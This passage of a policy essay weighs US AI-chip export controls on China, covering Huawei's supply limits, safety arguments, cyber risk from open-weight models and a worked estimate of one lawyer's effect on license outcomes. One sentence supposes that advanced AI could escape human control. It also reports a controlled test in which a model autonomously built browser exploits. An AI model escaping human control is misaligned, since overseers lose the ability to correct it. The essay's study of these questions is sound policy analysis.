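There is evidence that export controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts Chinese suppliers will have 86 percent of a $67 billion domestic market by 2030. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies trying to make China at least 70 percent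 self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Epoch AI suggests that controls could help Huawei by pushing more AI work onto its Ascend chips, which would expose faults in its software. Fixing those faults would make the chips more attractive to the next developer.

The reply is that Huawei is held back by supply rather than demand. It can't get enough HBM, and its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. More orders don't directly solve either problem. Huawei can also hold a large share of the Chinese market while supplying little compute, because chips there are scarce. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency well before 2022, and the hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong make it hard to argue that American permission to sell would end that policy.

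Huang's side can answer that Beijing is cautious because earlier controls showed that depending on American suppliers is risky. That may be right, but it weakens the case for loosening the controls now, since Beijing would be hard to persuade otherwise. Nvidia also earns money from every sale it is allowed to make, while the harm from a stronger Chinese military or AI industry would mostly fall on others.

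Supporters and critics of the controls disagree about whether money and practice can overcome Huawei's manufacturing limits. Epoch AI's figures favor the supporters' view for the next few years. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, when Huawei plans to stack layers of logic inside its chips and Chinese memory output should be much larger. The supporters' argument also depends on combining controls, because restricting AI chips gives Huawei more customers, while restricting lithography machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. A lawyer who closes a gap in the equipment rules may therefore do more to keep Huawei's chips from replacing restricted ones than a lawyer who tightens the chip rules further.

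### Whether slowing China makes AI safer

Some people accept that controls reduce China's compute but doubt that this reduces the danger from AI. The most capable models are American, so if advanced AI could escape human control, an American company would probably be the first to build one that does. Slowing China does not make American companies more careful, and they may use the extra lead to go faster. Controls also concentrate compute, and the power that comes with it, in the United States, which already has 72 percent of compute.

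Supporters answer that a longer lead gives companies time to be cautious. A company with a one-year lead could pause for three months of safety tests and still be ahead, while one with a three-month lead would lose its position. But no law requires the leader to use the time that way. American companies also compete with one another, and a longer lead over China does not reduce that pressure.

The case for delay is more concrete in cybersecurity. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, working autonomously in a controlled test, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so criminals everywhere get the same ability. If closed models reach a dangerous skill six months before open ones, software companies have six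 months to use the closed models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Doubters can reply that the delay helps only if defenders use it, and that many organizations take longer than six months to update their systems. Chip controls are also an indirect way to create this delay, because a small developer can distill or modify an existing model with few chips. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much stronger model than its predecessors.

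Critics also worry that controls make China's government less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Supporters respond that a country with fewer chips has more reason to want an agreement. Measurements of chips or benchmarks cannot show which prediction is right, because both concern what governments would do in negotiations that have not taken place.

### An illustrative leverage calculation

A simple model can relate these estimates to one lawyer's work. Suppose a license condition determines whether 100,000 chips end up serving Chinese developers, and a lawyer has a 5 percent chance of changing the condition so that they do not. Without that lawyer, there is an 80 percent chance that someone else would have made the same change. Smuggling and other substitutes replace half of the compute that the change removes. All four numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

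Expected effect = chips covered × chance of changing the condition × (1 − chance that someone else would have done it) × (1 − share replaced)

Without any replacement, this gives 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1,000 chips. If diversion offsets half of these, the result is 500 chips. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Low case | Effect (chips) | High case | Effect (chips) |
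|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of changing the condition | 5% | 1% | 100 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Chance that someone else would have done it | 80% | 95% | 125 | 50% | 1,250 |
| Share replaced | 50% | 90% | 100 | 0% | 1,000 |

The factors are multiplied, so doubling the number of chips has the same effect as doubling the lawyer's chance of success. The number of chips matters most because it varies most in practice. Some licenses cover a few hundred chips, while a definition in a worldwide rule can affect millions. Even an irreplaceable lawyer would raise the starting result only fivefold, to 2,500. On these numbers, choosing the right matter is more important than being irreplaceable.

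However, a lawyer's chance of success tends to be lower in larger cases, because cabinet officials, company executives and the president are more likely to make large decisions themselves. If the chance of changing a condition that covers a million chips is only 0.5 percent, the expected effect is again 500. Large decisions also attract more lawyers, so it is more likely that someone else would have spotted the same problem.

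In the starting case, the average of 500 chips comes from a 1 percent chance that the lawyer makes a difference nobody else would have made, amounting to 50,000 chips after replacement, and a 99 percent chance that the lawyer's presence changes nothing. Someone who works on 20 such conditions, all independent, has about an 18 percent chance of making that kind of difference at least once.

Five hundred H100s would cost about $15 million at $30,000 each, which is a lot for one piece of legal work. But they are less than 0.02 percent of China's estimated compute, and Nvidia is expected to produce that much every 11 or 12 minutes in 2026. One lawyer's average effect on one license would be far too small to show up in the national estimates or in the gap between models.

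The evidence can improve the assumption about the share replaced more than any other. The crude estimate is 42 to 67 percent, so half is a reasonable value. But that estimate is for China as a whole, and the share for a single license may be very different. A buyer refused 1,000 ordinary chips may easily find them elsewhere, while one refused 100,000 of the newest chips in a single data center probably cannot.

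The share replaced could exceed 100 percent if, as Huang's side fears, refusing sales helps Huawei so much that Chinese developers eventually have more compute than if the sales had gone ahead. The lawyer's work would then be expected to increase China's compute instead of reducing it as intended. For someone who thinks that slowing China makes AI more dangerous, a larger number in the table is a stronger reason not to take the job.
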